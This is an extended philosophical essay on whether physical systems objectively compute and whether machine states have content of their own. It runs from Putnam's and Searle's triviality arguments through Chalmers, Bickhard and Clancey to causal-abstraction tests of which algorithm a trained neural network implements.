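In the Chinese room argument, Searle accepts that a computer follows its program. A more radical objection is that running a program is not a fact about the machine. In 1988 Hilary Putnam, who had proposed machine functionalism two decades earlier, turned against it with a proof that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Two years later Searle claimed that, under the right interpretation, his wall runs WordStar, a word processor of the time.

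If either of them was right, the computational theory of mind has a problem. Suppose that having a belief consists in running a certain program. If rocks run every program, every rock believes that it is raining and also that it isn't. Anyone who finds this absurd has to give up the theory or show that rocks compute less than Putnam thought.

### Putnam's theorem

Putnam's proof is in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs it step by step. The proof concerns finite automata, machines with a finite list of states and a table that gives the state that follows each one. Putnam began with automata that take no input, such as one that alternates between two states, A and B.

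Putnam seems to have assumed that an object implements an automaton if its physical states can be paired with the automaton's states so that the physical changes match the transitions in the automaton's table. He also held that no ordinary object is ever in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation from changing sources keeps reaching it. Consider a rock during the four minutes after noon. Let s1 be the range of total states it passes through in the first minute, s2 the range for the second, and so on. Because no total state recurs, these ranges don't overlap. Define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4".

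| Minute | Rock's condition | Automaton's state |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A |
| 12:01 | s2 | B |
| 12:02 | s3 | A |
| 12:03 | s4 | B |

The rock has gone through A, B, A, B, as the automaton's table requires. The same method works for other automata. If an automaton goes through A, B, C and then stays in C, we can define A as "s1", B as "s2" and C as "s3 or s4". The method also works for a word processor, but we would have to divide the time into much shorter intervals because a word processor has vastly more states.

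Searle argued for a similar conclusion in much less detail. He held that computational properties are not intrinsic to physics, and that an object computes only relative to an observer who describes it that way. In his Chinese room argument, he had accepted that the machine had syntax but denied that it had semantics. He now thought the syntax depended on an observer too.

Chalmers thought the proof went wrong somewhere other than in treating "s1 or s3" as a state. One might complain that it isn't a real state, just two unrelated conditions with one name, but he didn't pursue this complaint because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

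### What the rock would have done

A calculator that shows 12 after someone enters 5 + 7 is adding, partly because it would have shown 13 if they had entered 5 + 8. Chalmers objects to Putnam that implementing an automaton always involves facts of this kind. The object has to be such that it *would* go into state B whenever it was in state A, however it got there, so it isn't enough that A happened to lead to B between noon and 12:04.

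The rock fails this test. If someone had kicked it at 12:01, it would have entered conditions that Putnam's definitions don't assign to A or B, because it never actually entered them. Putnam did argue that being in A caused the rock to go into B, since someone who knew all the laws of nature could have predicted the change. But his predictor also knows what will reach the rock from outside during the following minute. Chalmers points out that the earlier state is supposed to determine the later one without that information.

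The rock also lacks any counterpart to the parts of a table that a run doesn't use. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, where C leads to D and D leads to A. A machine built to follow this table would go into D if an engineer put it into C. Nothing about the rock corresponds to being in C. Putnam had matched the rock to one *trace* of the automaton, the series of states it passes through on one occasion, and many automata can have the same trace.

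Putnam distrusted claims about what would have happened, because a leading theory makes them depend on vague comparisons between possible worlds. Chalmers replied that he needed only the sort of regularity found in any law of nature, such as gravity, which would hardly count as a law if it held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

### Why simple automata remain too easy

Chalmers then found a way to repair Putnam's argument. Suppose an object contains a *clock*, a part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a *dial*, a part with many positions that stays wherever someone sets it. Many objects have both, and marks on a rock could serve as the dial.

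We can count the clock's first four states as A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and as C, D, A, B when it is at 2. If the object had started with the dial at 2, it would have gone from C to D to A, as the table requires. The dial has enough positions to cover any further states, so an object with a clock and a dial implements every finite automaton that takes no input.

Chalmers accepted this result but attributed it to the simplicity of automata that take no input. The state table of such an automaton can describe little more than a sequence of states that ends in a loop. A wind-up toy has that structure, and so does a videotape of someone's life, but a person could have responded differently if the world had been different.

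Putnam had also considered automata with inputs and outputs. He agreed that a rock can't implement all of these, since it doesn't give the right responses. But he argued that anything that gives the right responses implements every automaton that would give them. If so, what goes on inside makes no difference, and functionalism amounts to behaviourism.

Imagine one device that prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another that works out whether the number is prime, then prints 0 in either case. Chalmers showed that, on the definition so far, the first device implements the automaton that describes the second if we add a dial and a record of every input it has received, even though it never tests whether a number is prime. The record puts the device into a different state after every possible series of inputs. If we label each of these states with the state the prime-testing automaton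 would have reached after the same series, all the required conditionals are true. On this definition, a version of Block's lookup machine might even implement the same automaton as a person.

### Automata with many parts

Chalmers's solution was to require more structure in the states. A *combinatorial state automaton* has states made up of several components, and rules that determine how each component depends on the others. A physical system implements it only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and the regions affect one another according to those rules.

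A small example system has two components, X and Y, each either 0 or 1. At each step, X takes Y's previous value, and Y takes the opposite of X's previous value.

| X and Y now | X and Y next |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If we treat this as four states without parts, it is just a loop, and any clock implements it. To implement it as a combinatorial automaton, the rock needs one region for X and another for Y. If the left half of the rock goes through conditions l1 to l4 while the right half goes through r1 to r4, we can count l1 and l2 as X = 0, and l3 and l4 as X = 1. We can also count r1 and r4 as Y = 0, and r2 and r3 as Y = 1. The rock then matches the table for all four minutes.

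Suppose that in the second minute the right half had been in r1 instead of r2. X and Y would both have been 0, so by the table X should have stayed at 0. But the left half would still have gone on to l3, which counts as X = 1. Even if each half runs like a perfect clock, the rock fails the test, because the state of its right half doesn't affect what its left half does next. The test has to define X and Y by separate regions, because if one could define them by the condition of the whole rock, the trick with "s1 or s3" would work again.

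Chalmers found a way to get around even this requirement, but it takes an enormous amount of space. Every component has to store a record of all the components at every step. With three components, the system triples in size at each step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times as large. He thought that such a system still shouldn't count as an implementation, and suggested requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he left the details open. He also worried that his demand for separate regions was too strict, because ordinary computers move the same data around in memory.

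These problems concern borderline cases of the definition, and they don't show that Searle's wall runs WordStar. To run WordStar, the wall would need parts that respond to one another and to possible keystrokes as the program's components do. One computer can run many programs at once, so an observer can choose which computation to describe, but whether the description is true doesn't depend on the observer.

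Chalmers called this the easy half of the work. The harder half is to show that minds arise from the causal structure that a computation requires, and a theory of content faces a similar task. Very few objects have the definite structure of the two-component automaton, but that structure doesn't specify what X and Y are about, if they are about anything.

### Whether unused possibilities matter

Chalmers's answer fails if only the actual run matters, as Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. Bishop describes a robot that looks at a red square and repeatedly reports its colour. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the robot's program gives it an experience of red. Because the robot's input never changes, it never uses most of the transitions in its table, such as those for a green square.

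Now someone deletes the unused transitions one by one. Eventually the robot can only go through a fixed series of states, like clockwork, and any object with a reliable clock can match that. If Chalmers is right, the robot's experience must change or disappear somewhere along the way. Bishop finds it incredible that deleting transitions the robot is not using could change what it experiences, so he concludes that the clockwork robot has the same experience as the original. If running a program were enough for experience, then experience would be everywhere.

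Chalmers objected that the clockwork robot is no longer sensitive to its input. Bishop replied that a broken connection between the robot's camera and the memory that holds its image would have the same effect, and it is hard to believe that this would end the experience of red. But the cases differ, because with a broken connection the rest of the program would still respond if someone changed the image in memory. Chalmers made the same point about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, whose brains would still respond to stimulation that bypassed their senses.

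Bishop's argument has some force against computational theories of *experience*, because it is natural to think that what someone feels now depends on what is happening now. It has much less force against theories of content. A fuel gauge stuck at "half full" gives the driver no information about the fuel level, even if the tank happens to be half full. A working gauge is informative because it would have shown something else if the tank had been empty.

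The same goes for the robot. Before the deletions, its internal state could distinguish red squares from green ones. Once the transitions for green are deleted, the robot would say "red" in front of anything, so there is less reason to say that its state represents redness in particular. Content could plausibly fade step by step in this way, even if it would be strange for a feeling to do so.

### Meaning or mechanism

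*Computation in Context* (2024) reports that few philosophers now accept that computational descriptions are trivial. Most reply to Putnam and Searle by proposing a general restriction on what counts as implementing a computation. Chalmers's restriction concerns causes and counterfactuals. Two rival restrictions are especially important for the question of content.

Fodor's "no computation without representation" is a *semantic* account. It excludes the rock because its states s1 and s3 aren't about anything. It also explains why people naturally describe a calculator as adding numbers rather than changing voltages.

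The drawback is that the semantic account can't use computation to explain where content comes from. If someone says that a brain state is about Paris because of the computation the brain is carrying out, they have to show that the brain is computing. On the semantic account, this means showing that its states already represent something, so the explanation is circular. One can still hold the semantic account and say that content comes from something else, such as causal links to the world. Computation then explains only how one contentful thought leads to another, which was roughly Fodor's position.

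*Mechanistic* accounts avoid the circle because they require parts with the right function, but don't require those parts to mean anything. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) summarises the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's version, in which the states may be voltages, positions of cogs or anything else that can play the same role. The rock doesn't compute on this account, because none of its parts has the function of following a rule.

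An electronic gate shows how much such an account settles. This one gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means "true" | If low means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low | high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high | low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
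| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The gate computes AND if high voltage means "true", and OR if low voltage does. Nothing inside it favours either reading. But however we label the voltages, the gate responds in the same way to all those in the high range, and differently to those in the low range. Piccinini's account needs only facts about how the gate responds, which an observer's labels can't change.

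The mechanistic account therefore makes computation objective but leaves out meaning. This is acceptable for a theory of content, because it lets us ask what a system needs besides computation to represent something. The account does depend on the idea of a function. Engineers give a gate its function, but a neuron's would have to come from another source, such as evolution.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

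In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defends the view that computation depends on an observer. (PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that he wasn't speaking for the company.) He argues that computation is a way of describing physical processes, and that only a conscious being can supply the description.

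Lerchner starts from the fact that voltages vary continuously. A circuit may settle near 5 volts on its own, but treating a range of voltages as a single symbol, such as "1", is a further step, which he calls *alphabetization*. He thinks this step requires a *mapmaker*, an agent that already has concepts and assigns symbols to them. In his view, the mapmaker gets its concepts from experience, for example by seeing many red things and extracting what they have in common. He concludes that consciousness has to come before concepts, and concepts before computation, so a theory that derives consciousness from computation gets the order backwards.

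Lerchner's argument is about consciousness, but if he is right about computation and concepts, it also threatens the idea that a machine could have content of its own. His main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. The series is a melody under one decoding key, the same melody backwards under another, and a list of share prices under a third. He concludes that the voltages themselves don't carry out any particular computation, and says that grouping them into digits, as Piccinini does, already requires a mapmaker.

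The example shows that *labels* are arbitrary, as the gate did. Ma and Kanai reply that labelling a state is different from identifying it by what it does. Calling the gate's high voltage "true" can't be a mistake about the gate. But anyone who says that the gate distinguishes 4.4 volts from 4.6 is predicting that a small change in an input will sometimes change the output, and an experiment can prove them wrong. Ma and Kanai also point out, as Chalmers did in reply to Putnam, that the melody is only one series of states, whereas a computing device is organised to produce many different series in different circumstances.

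Lerchner would say that anyone who picks out a physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state" has already alphabetized it. Ma and Kanai concede that a scientist has to decide where a system begins and ends, and which interventions to consider, but they insist that evidence constrains these decisions in a way that it doesn't constrain labels. That seems right. Hearts pumped blood before there were biologists, even though biologists have to decide what counts as part of a heart.

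Bishop returned to the subject with S. J. Nasuto in *From Maps to Metabolism*, which defends Lerchner against mechanistic accounts. Two machines made of different materials can carry out the same computation, so the computation must be an abstract type that both belong to. The paper argues that someone then has to identify which systems belong to the type. But this confuses belonging to a type with being identified as belonging to it. Someone has to weigh a boulder to find out whether it belongs to the abstract type "weighing more than a tonne", but the boulder was just as heavy beforehand.

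The paper argues more convincingly that even if a mechanism objectively computes, its states may mean nothing *to it*. Bishop and Nasuto think that states matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive. They cite an experiment in which a culture of rat neurons controlled a small robot and showed no sign of understanding or of acting on its own account. Almost any theory would predict this of some neurons in a dish, so the experiment gives little support to theirs. Perhaps a system's states can mean something to it only if it has needs of some kind, but that would be a further condition on having content and no reason to doubt that computers compute.

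Lerchner also argues that meaning has no causal effect in a machine. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would do so even if the symbol referred to nothing. But a neuron fires because of voltages and chemicals, so by the same reasoning meaning would have no effect in brains either. Lerchner avoids this conclusion by holding that a person's concepts are themselves physical states of the body. He then has to explain why a machine's contents couldn't be physical too, and he answers that genuine concepts require experience. The forum essay *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy* quotes a critic, Alex Bogdan, who says this "risks deciding the issue by definition".

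The mapmaker's own brain raises a similar difficulty. If a conscious agent has to sort continuous states into discrete ones, another agent seems to be needed to sort the first agent's states. Lerchner answers that the organism's metabolism sorts the brain's states directly, so no one inside the brain reads them. He therefore accepts that a physical system can sort states without an outside interpreter. It isn't clear why training couldn't produce a network that does the same, unless, once again, only a conscious system can count as doing so.

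Lerchner accepts that giving an AI system sensors and limbs solves "the referential aspect" of connecting symbols to the world. He denies only that this would make the system experience anything or make sense of its situation for itself. This is a considerable concession about content, because a symbol that refers to something has at least one kind of content.

### Which algorithm a neural network uses

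Putnam's problem also arises in AI research, when researchers try to find out which algorithm a trained network has learned. For example, a network might receive four items and answer "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. It could check whether each pair matches and then compare the results, or it could do something quite different that gives the same answers.

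*Causal abstraction* is a way of testing such a hypothesis. A higher-level algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if, under some mapping between them, interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. Researchers look for some internal activity that seems to carry the answer to "do the first two items match?" They run the network on an input in which both pairs match, but replace that activity with the activity from an input whose first two items differ. If the hypothesis is right, the network's answer should switch from "yes" to "no". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

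This seems to be what Chalmers recommended, since it tests what the network would do as well as what it does, but the mapping leaves a loophole. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers first apply a reversible function, called an *alignment map*, to the activity in a layer. They make the swap in the transformed numbers and then reverse the transformation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if this function can be arbitrarily complicated.

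They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, for swaps of this kind, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
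- The network gives the right answers.

The authors think these assumptions are reasonable for many real networks, though they say that the second and third can fail. Much of the problem comes from the second. If every input leaves a distinct trace in every layer, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the activity, and so determine what the algorithm would do with it. By the third assumption, there is always some activity that will produce the answer the algorithm requires. A layer like this plays the same role as the record of inputs that let Chalmers's zero-printing device pass for a prime-tester.

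The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They began with a small three-layer network that solved the matching task with over 99% accuracy. Accuracy under intervention fell sharply in the third layer with *linear* maps, which in this experiment could only rotate or reflect the space of activity. With more flexible, non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer for two of the three algorithms they tried. For the third algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in a single step, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their flexible maps weren't powerful enough for it.

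They also tested a network whose weights were still random. It had learned nothing, yet the most complex map reached over 80%.

The results for language models were more striking. Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then chooses the right one. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but the researchers could match the algorithm to models of every size, and for models with random weights the match was perfect. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

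A random network hasn't learned who receives the mango, so the ability must come from the alignment map. If a researcher cites a successful intervention as evidence that some activity in a model represents who the recipient is, the result may reflect what the map has learned rather than what the model has. Researchers had already debated this problem with probes, since a powerful probe can compute a property that the network never uses.

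One remedy is to allow only linear maps. The theorem doesn't hold for these. In the largest Pythia model, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, from about step 3,000 of training, while an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect throughout, even before training began. But some evidence suggests that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself on the task, so they may perform part of the computation themselves. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

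Researchers can also check a map against a network with random weights. If the map does as well there, its success is little evidence of what the trained network has learned. They can also test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned to handle particular names and had not found a general rule in the model for telling the giver from the recipient.

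## Clancey's robots and the drawing program AARON: whose representations are they?

A researcher who credits a network with a computation that the alignment map performs has mistaken part of the analysis for part of the machine. People can make a similar mistake about programs they wrote themselves. Clancey (1989) argued in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling* that cognitive scientists often described a machine's behaviour from outside and then mistook the description for a mechanism inside it.

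Take a robot that turns left whenever something presses its front bumper. Someone watching it cross a room might say that it knows its way around the furniture. Its designer may have written "avoid tables" in a notebook. The robot has a bumper, a switch and two motors. "Knows its way around the furniture" describes a pattern that the observer noticed, and no part of the robot corresponds to it. Clancey therefore asked where a machine's knowledge is, and whether its representations belong to the robot, the designer or an observer. (He called every program that models thinking a "robot", even one without a body, because he thought researchers needed more distance from their programs.)

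### Four places to put the knowledge

From the mid-1970s, most researchers agreed that a problem-solving program should contain facts about the world and a procedure for drawing conclusions from them. A robot with a *classical planner* might store a map of a building, some rules about doors and a list of things that can go wrong, and use them to work out what to do. Schank's restaurant script belongs to the same tradition. On this approach, the robot's knowledge is in its memory. Clancey objected that the designer has stored descriptions of regularities that an observer would see in the robot's dealings with the world, and has called these descriptions knowledge.

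Stanley Rosenschein worried that the meaning of such entries shifted with the designer's interpretation, so he wrote a formal specification of how the machine's states should vary with its surroundings and compiled it into a digital circuit. A specification might require, for example, that a certain wire carry a high voltage whenever there is an obstacle ahead. The finished circuit contains no sentence about obstacles, so the knowledge is in the designer's specification. Clancey objected that a specification is also writing, which its author can reinterpret. That is true, but once the circuit is built, reinterpreting the specification doesn't change when the wire carries a high voltage.

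Philip Agre's program played a video game in which a penguin kicks ice cubes to destroy bees. Its basic terms identified things by their relation to what the penguin was doing, as in "the-ice-cube-that-the-ice-cube-I-just-kicked-will-collide-with", and it had no map of the whole scene. Such a term is *indexical*, because what it picks out depends on the situation of whoever uses it, as with "here" or "my left". It is also functional, because the program deals with ice cubes only as things to kick. Clancey held that the knowledge in this case lay in the capacity to maintain a changing relationship with the surroundings. He admitted that Agre's programs might not differ fundamentally from conventional ones, and that the hyphenated terms perhaps only made explicit how programs already use their variables.

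AARON, a program by the artist Harold Cohen, drew pictures of people standing in a garden. Cohen wanted new drawings, so he couldn't store descriptions of them in advance, and any description of the world he built in would limit what AARON could draw. He therefore made each decision depend on the drawing so far. AARON never fully planned a line, and it kept no internal picture of the whole drawing. It followed simple rules about the flat page, such as finding enough space for the next figure. A viewer sees one person standing behind a plant, but according to Clancey, the viewer attributes that depth to the drawing.

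The question "whose representations are they?" may need more than one answer for the same machine. When AARON draws a garden, the viewer represents its depth. But AARON itself may represent whether there is enough space for another figure, because its next move depends on that even if nobody looks at the picture.

Clancey also concluded, more broadly, that all representations are subjective and that no description of a machine is objective. His examples don't support this. They show that a designer and an observer can describe a robot in different terms, but whether the bumper works the switch doesn't depend on the description. His narrower and more useful conclusion was that all four programs still contain their designer's *ontology*, a prior decision about what kinds of thing there are. Agre, for example, decided that there would be bees and ice cubes. A string such as "potentially-attacking-bee"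 might control what the program does without being the program's own way of seeing the world.

The *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969, is a different problem. It concerns what to update after an action. Bickhard, in *Why Children Don’t have to Solve the Frame Problems*, illustrates it with a robot that moves a book to another room. The robot has to change its record of where the book is but not its record of the book's colour, unless there was a shower of paint on the way and the robot had no umbrella. The walls will stay where they are, unless the book was resting on a switch connected to a bomb. Nobody can list all the exceptions. The frame problem would arise even if the records meant something to the robot.

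### The interpreter regress

Suppose the string BEE in a program's memory means bees only because someone links it to bees. The designer can make this link because the designer can already think about bees. For the string to mean bees to the program, the program seems to need an interpreter of its own. But that interpreter can link BEE to bees only if it has some representation of bees, which will need another interpreter. The series either never ends or ends with a person, in which case the meaning belongs to the person.

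Critics have often used this regress against Fodor's Mentalese. *Regress Arguments against the Language of Thought* (Laurence and Margolis, 1997) sets out versions about how people learn a language, how they understand it and how it has meaning. If English sentences have meaning because they express Mentalese sentences, the meaning of the Mentalese sentences also needs explaining. Explaining it with a further inner language starts the regress. If something else explains it, perhaps that could explain the meaning of English directly, making Mentalese unnecessary.

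Mark Bickhard, an American philosopher and psychologist, extends the argument to almost every theory of representation. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S. They are useful because an operator can send dots along a wire, but they get their content from the letter. In *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, Bickhard calls the assumption that all representation works this way *encodingism*. One code can stand for another, and that for a third, but the chain would have to end in a symbol X that gets its content from nothing else. Under encodingism, we can say only that X represents whatever it represents, which gives it no content.

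The bottom symbol can't borrow content from another representation, but it might get its content from something that isn't a representation, such as a causal link to bees. Bickhard (1998) replies in *Whither Representation?* that such links are everywhere and mean something only to those who know about them. Smoke is correlated with fire, and neutrinos arriving on Earth are correlated with fusion in the sun, but for billions of years neither represented anything to anyone.

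Bickhard is right that a symbol needs more than a link to the world to represent something. But he also objects that the system doesn't know what its symbol is linked to, and representation doesn't require that knowledge. A small child can think about dogs without knowing which brain activity carries the thought or what that activity corresponds to. If every representation needed another representation of its link to the world, nobody could have any.

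### Used but not understood

Fodor answered the regress about understanding by comparing the brain to a computer. A programmer writes in a language such as C, and a program called a compiler translates the text into machine code. Nothing translates the machine code, because engineers build the processor so that one string of bits makes it add and another makes it fetch something from memory. Fodor thought that a brain similarly uses Mentalese without having to understand it as a person understands English.

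This ends the series of interpreters. It may also largely settle what an instruction to add or fetch means, but it doesn't settle what BEE means. The processor would treat that string the same way if the designer had meant it to stand for wasps, just as the strings about Moby worked equally well when they were about numbers. Fodor explained how a machine can run without an interpreter, but he needed a separate account of what its symbols are about.

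Laurence and Margolis think that Fodor also failed to answer the charge that Mentalese is a detour. He imagined a critic asking why the explanation couldn't stop at English, and replied that people have to learn English, whereas Mentalese is innate. That answers the regress objection about learning a language but not the one about understanding it. Laurence and Margolis offer a better defence by pointing out that Fodor had other reasons to believe in Mentalese, such as people's ability to reason about imaginary or unfamiliar situations, which seems to need an unlimited supply of structured thoughts. Those reasons would still stand if a single theory of meaning covered both English and Mentalese. So the regress doesn't refute Mentalese, but it does show that introducing an inner language doesn't by itself explain meaning.

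Dennett replies that an inner interpreter can be broken down into simpler parts. Suppose a psychologist explains vision by imagining a little man in the head, a *homunculus*, who looks at an inner picture. This explains nothing if the little man has to see as well as the whole person does. But the psychologist can replace him with a committee whose members are each less clever than he was. One might look for edges and another for movement. The psychologist then replaces each member with a committee of still simpler ones, and so on until the jobs are so simple that a switch can do them and no interpreter remains.

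This works well as an account of *abilities*, because programmers divide up difficult tasks in just this way. It is less clear that content can be divided up too. A beekeeper represents bees and a switch doesn't, so representation must begin in states somewhere between them. Dennett can reasonably refuse to say exactly where, as biologists refuse to name the first mammal. But biologists can say which features built up gradually as mammals evolved, and Dennett needs a similar account of content, since most ways of connecting a million switches represent nothing.

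### Bickhard's alternative

Bickhard thinks the missing requirement is anticipation. On his theory, *interactivism*, a system represents its surroundings by anticipating what would happen if it acted, in a way that lets it detect when it is wrong.

His example is a machine with a part that interacts with its surroundings and ends in one of two states, A or B. When goal G202 is active, state A leads the machine to use strategy S27, and state B leads it to use S433. For instance, the machine could be a robot that tests a closed door by nudging it, and G202 could be the goal of getting through.

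| Result of the nudge | What the robot does | What it anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| A | S27: pulls the handle | Pulling will lead to the internal state "way clear" |
| B | S433: pushes | Pushing will lead to the internal state "way clear" |

According to Bickhard, state A alone has no content. It only separates the surroundings that produce A from those that produce B. A gets its content by indicating that S27 will work here. If the robot pulls and the "way clear" state doesn't follow, the indication was false, and the robot can respond by pushing or by changing its rule for next time. It doesn't need an outside interpreter to compare the state it reached with the state it anticipated, because both are inside it.

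The account would be circular if the robot had to represent its goal. Bickhard answers that a goal can be a kind of switch. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature and turns the furnace on or off, without any description of a warm room.

More complicated representations are supposed to be webs of such indications. A child can turn a toy block, look at it from another side, chew it or throw it, and each of these possibilities leads to the others. The whole web stays the same when the child puts the block in a box and walks away, but not when someone burns it. Bickhard suggests that to represent the block as an object is to have a web connected and stable in this way.

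When the drinks machine that went to Panama accepted the wrong coin, nothing in it registered a failure, and only the owners could call it a mistake. The door robot's failure, by contrast, changes what it does next even if nobody is watching. This difference seems real, and it doesn't depend on knowing what any state corresponds to.

The resulting content is thin, though. State A indicates that pulling will work here, whatever the reason, which might be a door, a heavy curtain or an engineer playing a trick. This is very different from the thought that Napoleon was exiled to Elba, which doesn't predict the result of any particular action. Bickhard says he can extend the theory to numbers, abstractions and language, following the psychologist Jean Piaget, but that extension is most of the work.

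Another difficulty is that a designer gave the robot its goal, G202, so getting stuck at the door may be a failure only from the designer's point of view. Bickhard, in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, recognises that if functions depend on an observer, any content based on them does too. He therefore tries to base function on self-maintenance. A flame, for example, helps maintain itself by producing the heat that keeps it burning. A more complicated system can switch between different ways of keeping itself going as conditions change. On Bickhard's account, whatever helps such a system to persist has a function, whether or not there is an observer.

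Bickhard's account of self-maintenance suits animals better than robots. A robot that opens doors, or a program that fills empty space on a page, would last just as long if it did its job badly, unless its owner got rid of it. Bickhard believed that people could build machines with content of their own, but if he is right about self-maintenance, such machines would need more than sensors and a list of goals.

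### Labels on a trained network

No designer chooses the codes in a neural network's middle layers, but Bickhard argued in the early 1990s that this doesn't show that whatever meaning they have belongs to the network. He argued that training produces a correspondence between patterns of activity and kinds of input, but the network doesn't learn that the correspondence exists or what the patterns correspond to. On his account, anyone who calls a pattern a representation is adding their own knowledge of both.

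Suppose a researcher finds a pattern in a language model that is strong when the model processes texts about Paris and weak otherwise, and labels it "Paris". The researcher can do this because they have read the texts and know of the city. But the pattern may also correlate with the token "Paris", French addresses or the style of travel guides. Bickhard makes the same point about activity in the eye, which corresponds to the light falling on it, the table that reflected the light, the same table yesterday and the trees it was made from.

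Researchers can narrow down the possibilities by checking whether the pattern appears in a Hindi text about the city, or in an English one about the Trojan prince. They can also strengthen the pattern artificially in a text about Rome and see whether the model starts to mention the Seine. If a label passes such tests, researchers can use it to predict what the network will do. Even a label that seemed natural is wrong about the network if it fails them.

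Bickhard replies that finding out what a pattern *does* tells only an observer, and not the system itself, which of the pattern's many correspondences matters to the system. But this again requires a system to know what its own states correspond to, and people don't meet that requirement either. Neuroscientists have to work out which of a rat's brain cells respond to a particular corner of its cage, and nobody infers from this that the rat can't tell where it is.

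The researcher therefore chose the word "Paris" and decided to treat these texts as one group, but the pattern's causes and effects are facts about the network. An English label can still suggest too much, because a person's concept of Paris includes that it is a place one can visit, and a pattern may pass every test so far without anything in the network corresponding to that.

### Where the designer's viewpoint goes

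Clancey thought that learning made no difference, because a program keeps its designer's ontology however learning changes its structures. This fits some networks well. If a developer trains a network to sort photographs into ten categories and labels wolves as "dog", the network can answer only in those categories, even though the developer didn't write its inner code. Bickhard likewise describes training as aiming at "a designed standard, set by the trainer".

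A language model has no such list, and its training objective, predicting the next token, isn't defined in terms of cities or people. The categories come from text written by many people who never agreed on an ontology. Developers still choose the texts and the token vocabulary, and raters later score the model's answers.

The training objective matters most because it determines what counts as an error. If a pamphlet opens by claiming that the earth is flat, the most likely next sentence is false, so a model that predicts a true one will usually score worse. Later training moves the standard closer to what raters approve of. People set the standard at both stages, as they did for the robot at the door.

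The designer doesn't write a trained network's inner code, but people's viewpoints remain in the data, the objective and the labels. What the network represents doesn't necessarily belong to those people, because Clancey's questions of where a representation came from and who owns it can have different answers. Children, for example, get most of their categories from adults, who also correct their mistakes, but a child's thought about a dog is still the child's.

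Bickhard's test gives a less simple result. During training, a language model's prediction errors constantly change its weights. But the training procedure compares the predictions with the actual text, so whether the *system* detects its errors depends on whether the procedure counts as part of the system. After training, the weights usually stay fixed. The case is clearer when a model works as an agent, for example by running code, reading the error message and trying something else. A failed action then changes what the system does next without a person intervening. At first this would support attributing only modest contents to the system, such as that a certain command will work on a certain computer, and the worry about whose goal it is would remain.

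### How a system could begin to represent anything

A network starts with random weights, which presumably represent nothing. If it later represents Paris, it must have gone from representing nothing to representing something. Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that philosophers have no good account of this change, because their theories begin with systems that already represent.

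Wu separates three things that people may mean by "representation". Tree rings carry *natural information* about a tree's age, simply because the two are correlated. A *statistical encoding* is a compressed record of regularities in data, and the vectors in a language model are at least that. A *content-manipulable representation* meets a higher standard. It is directed at a particular thing, the system uses it in a way that depends on what it is about, and it can be wrong in a way that counts as failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement.

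Wu then examines five approaches, including Fodor's, and asks how each would explain a system's first representation of this kind. Fodor starts with a mind that already has symbols. He argued that nobody could learn a basic concept by testing hypotheses, because they would need the concept to state the hypothesis. Calling the concepts innate only moves the question to evolution. Theories based on natural selection start with creatures that already use inner states to guide behaviour. Wu says each explanation assumes some representational organisation, which itself needs explaining. This resembles the interpreter regress, except that each step leads to an earlier stage in the system's history instead of another interpreter.

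The argument is strong against Fodor and weaker against accounts based on natural selection. Wu grants that selection itself assumes nothing about representation, but objects that the states must already guide behaviour *as* representations. A biologist could leave out "as representations" and say, in physical and historical terms, that an inner state varies with the amount of light and causes a creature to move, and that creatures like this survive more often. Wu replies that this description doesn't explain why the state *counts* as representing light. Anyone who thinks representing consists in having the right causes, effects and history will say nothing more needs explaining.

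Wu wants a theory of the change to describe the earlier system without assuming that it represents anything, and to make clear why the later one does. Interactivism, which isn't among Wu's five approaches, meets the first condition well, since it begins with switches and final states. It has more difficulty with the second, because a critic can accept that the door robot compares two states and acts on the difference, and still ask why this amounts to a claim about the door.

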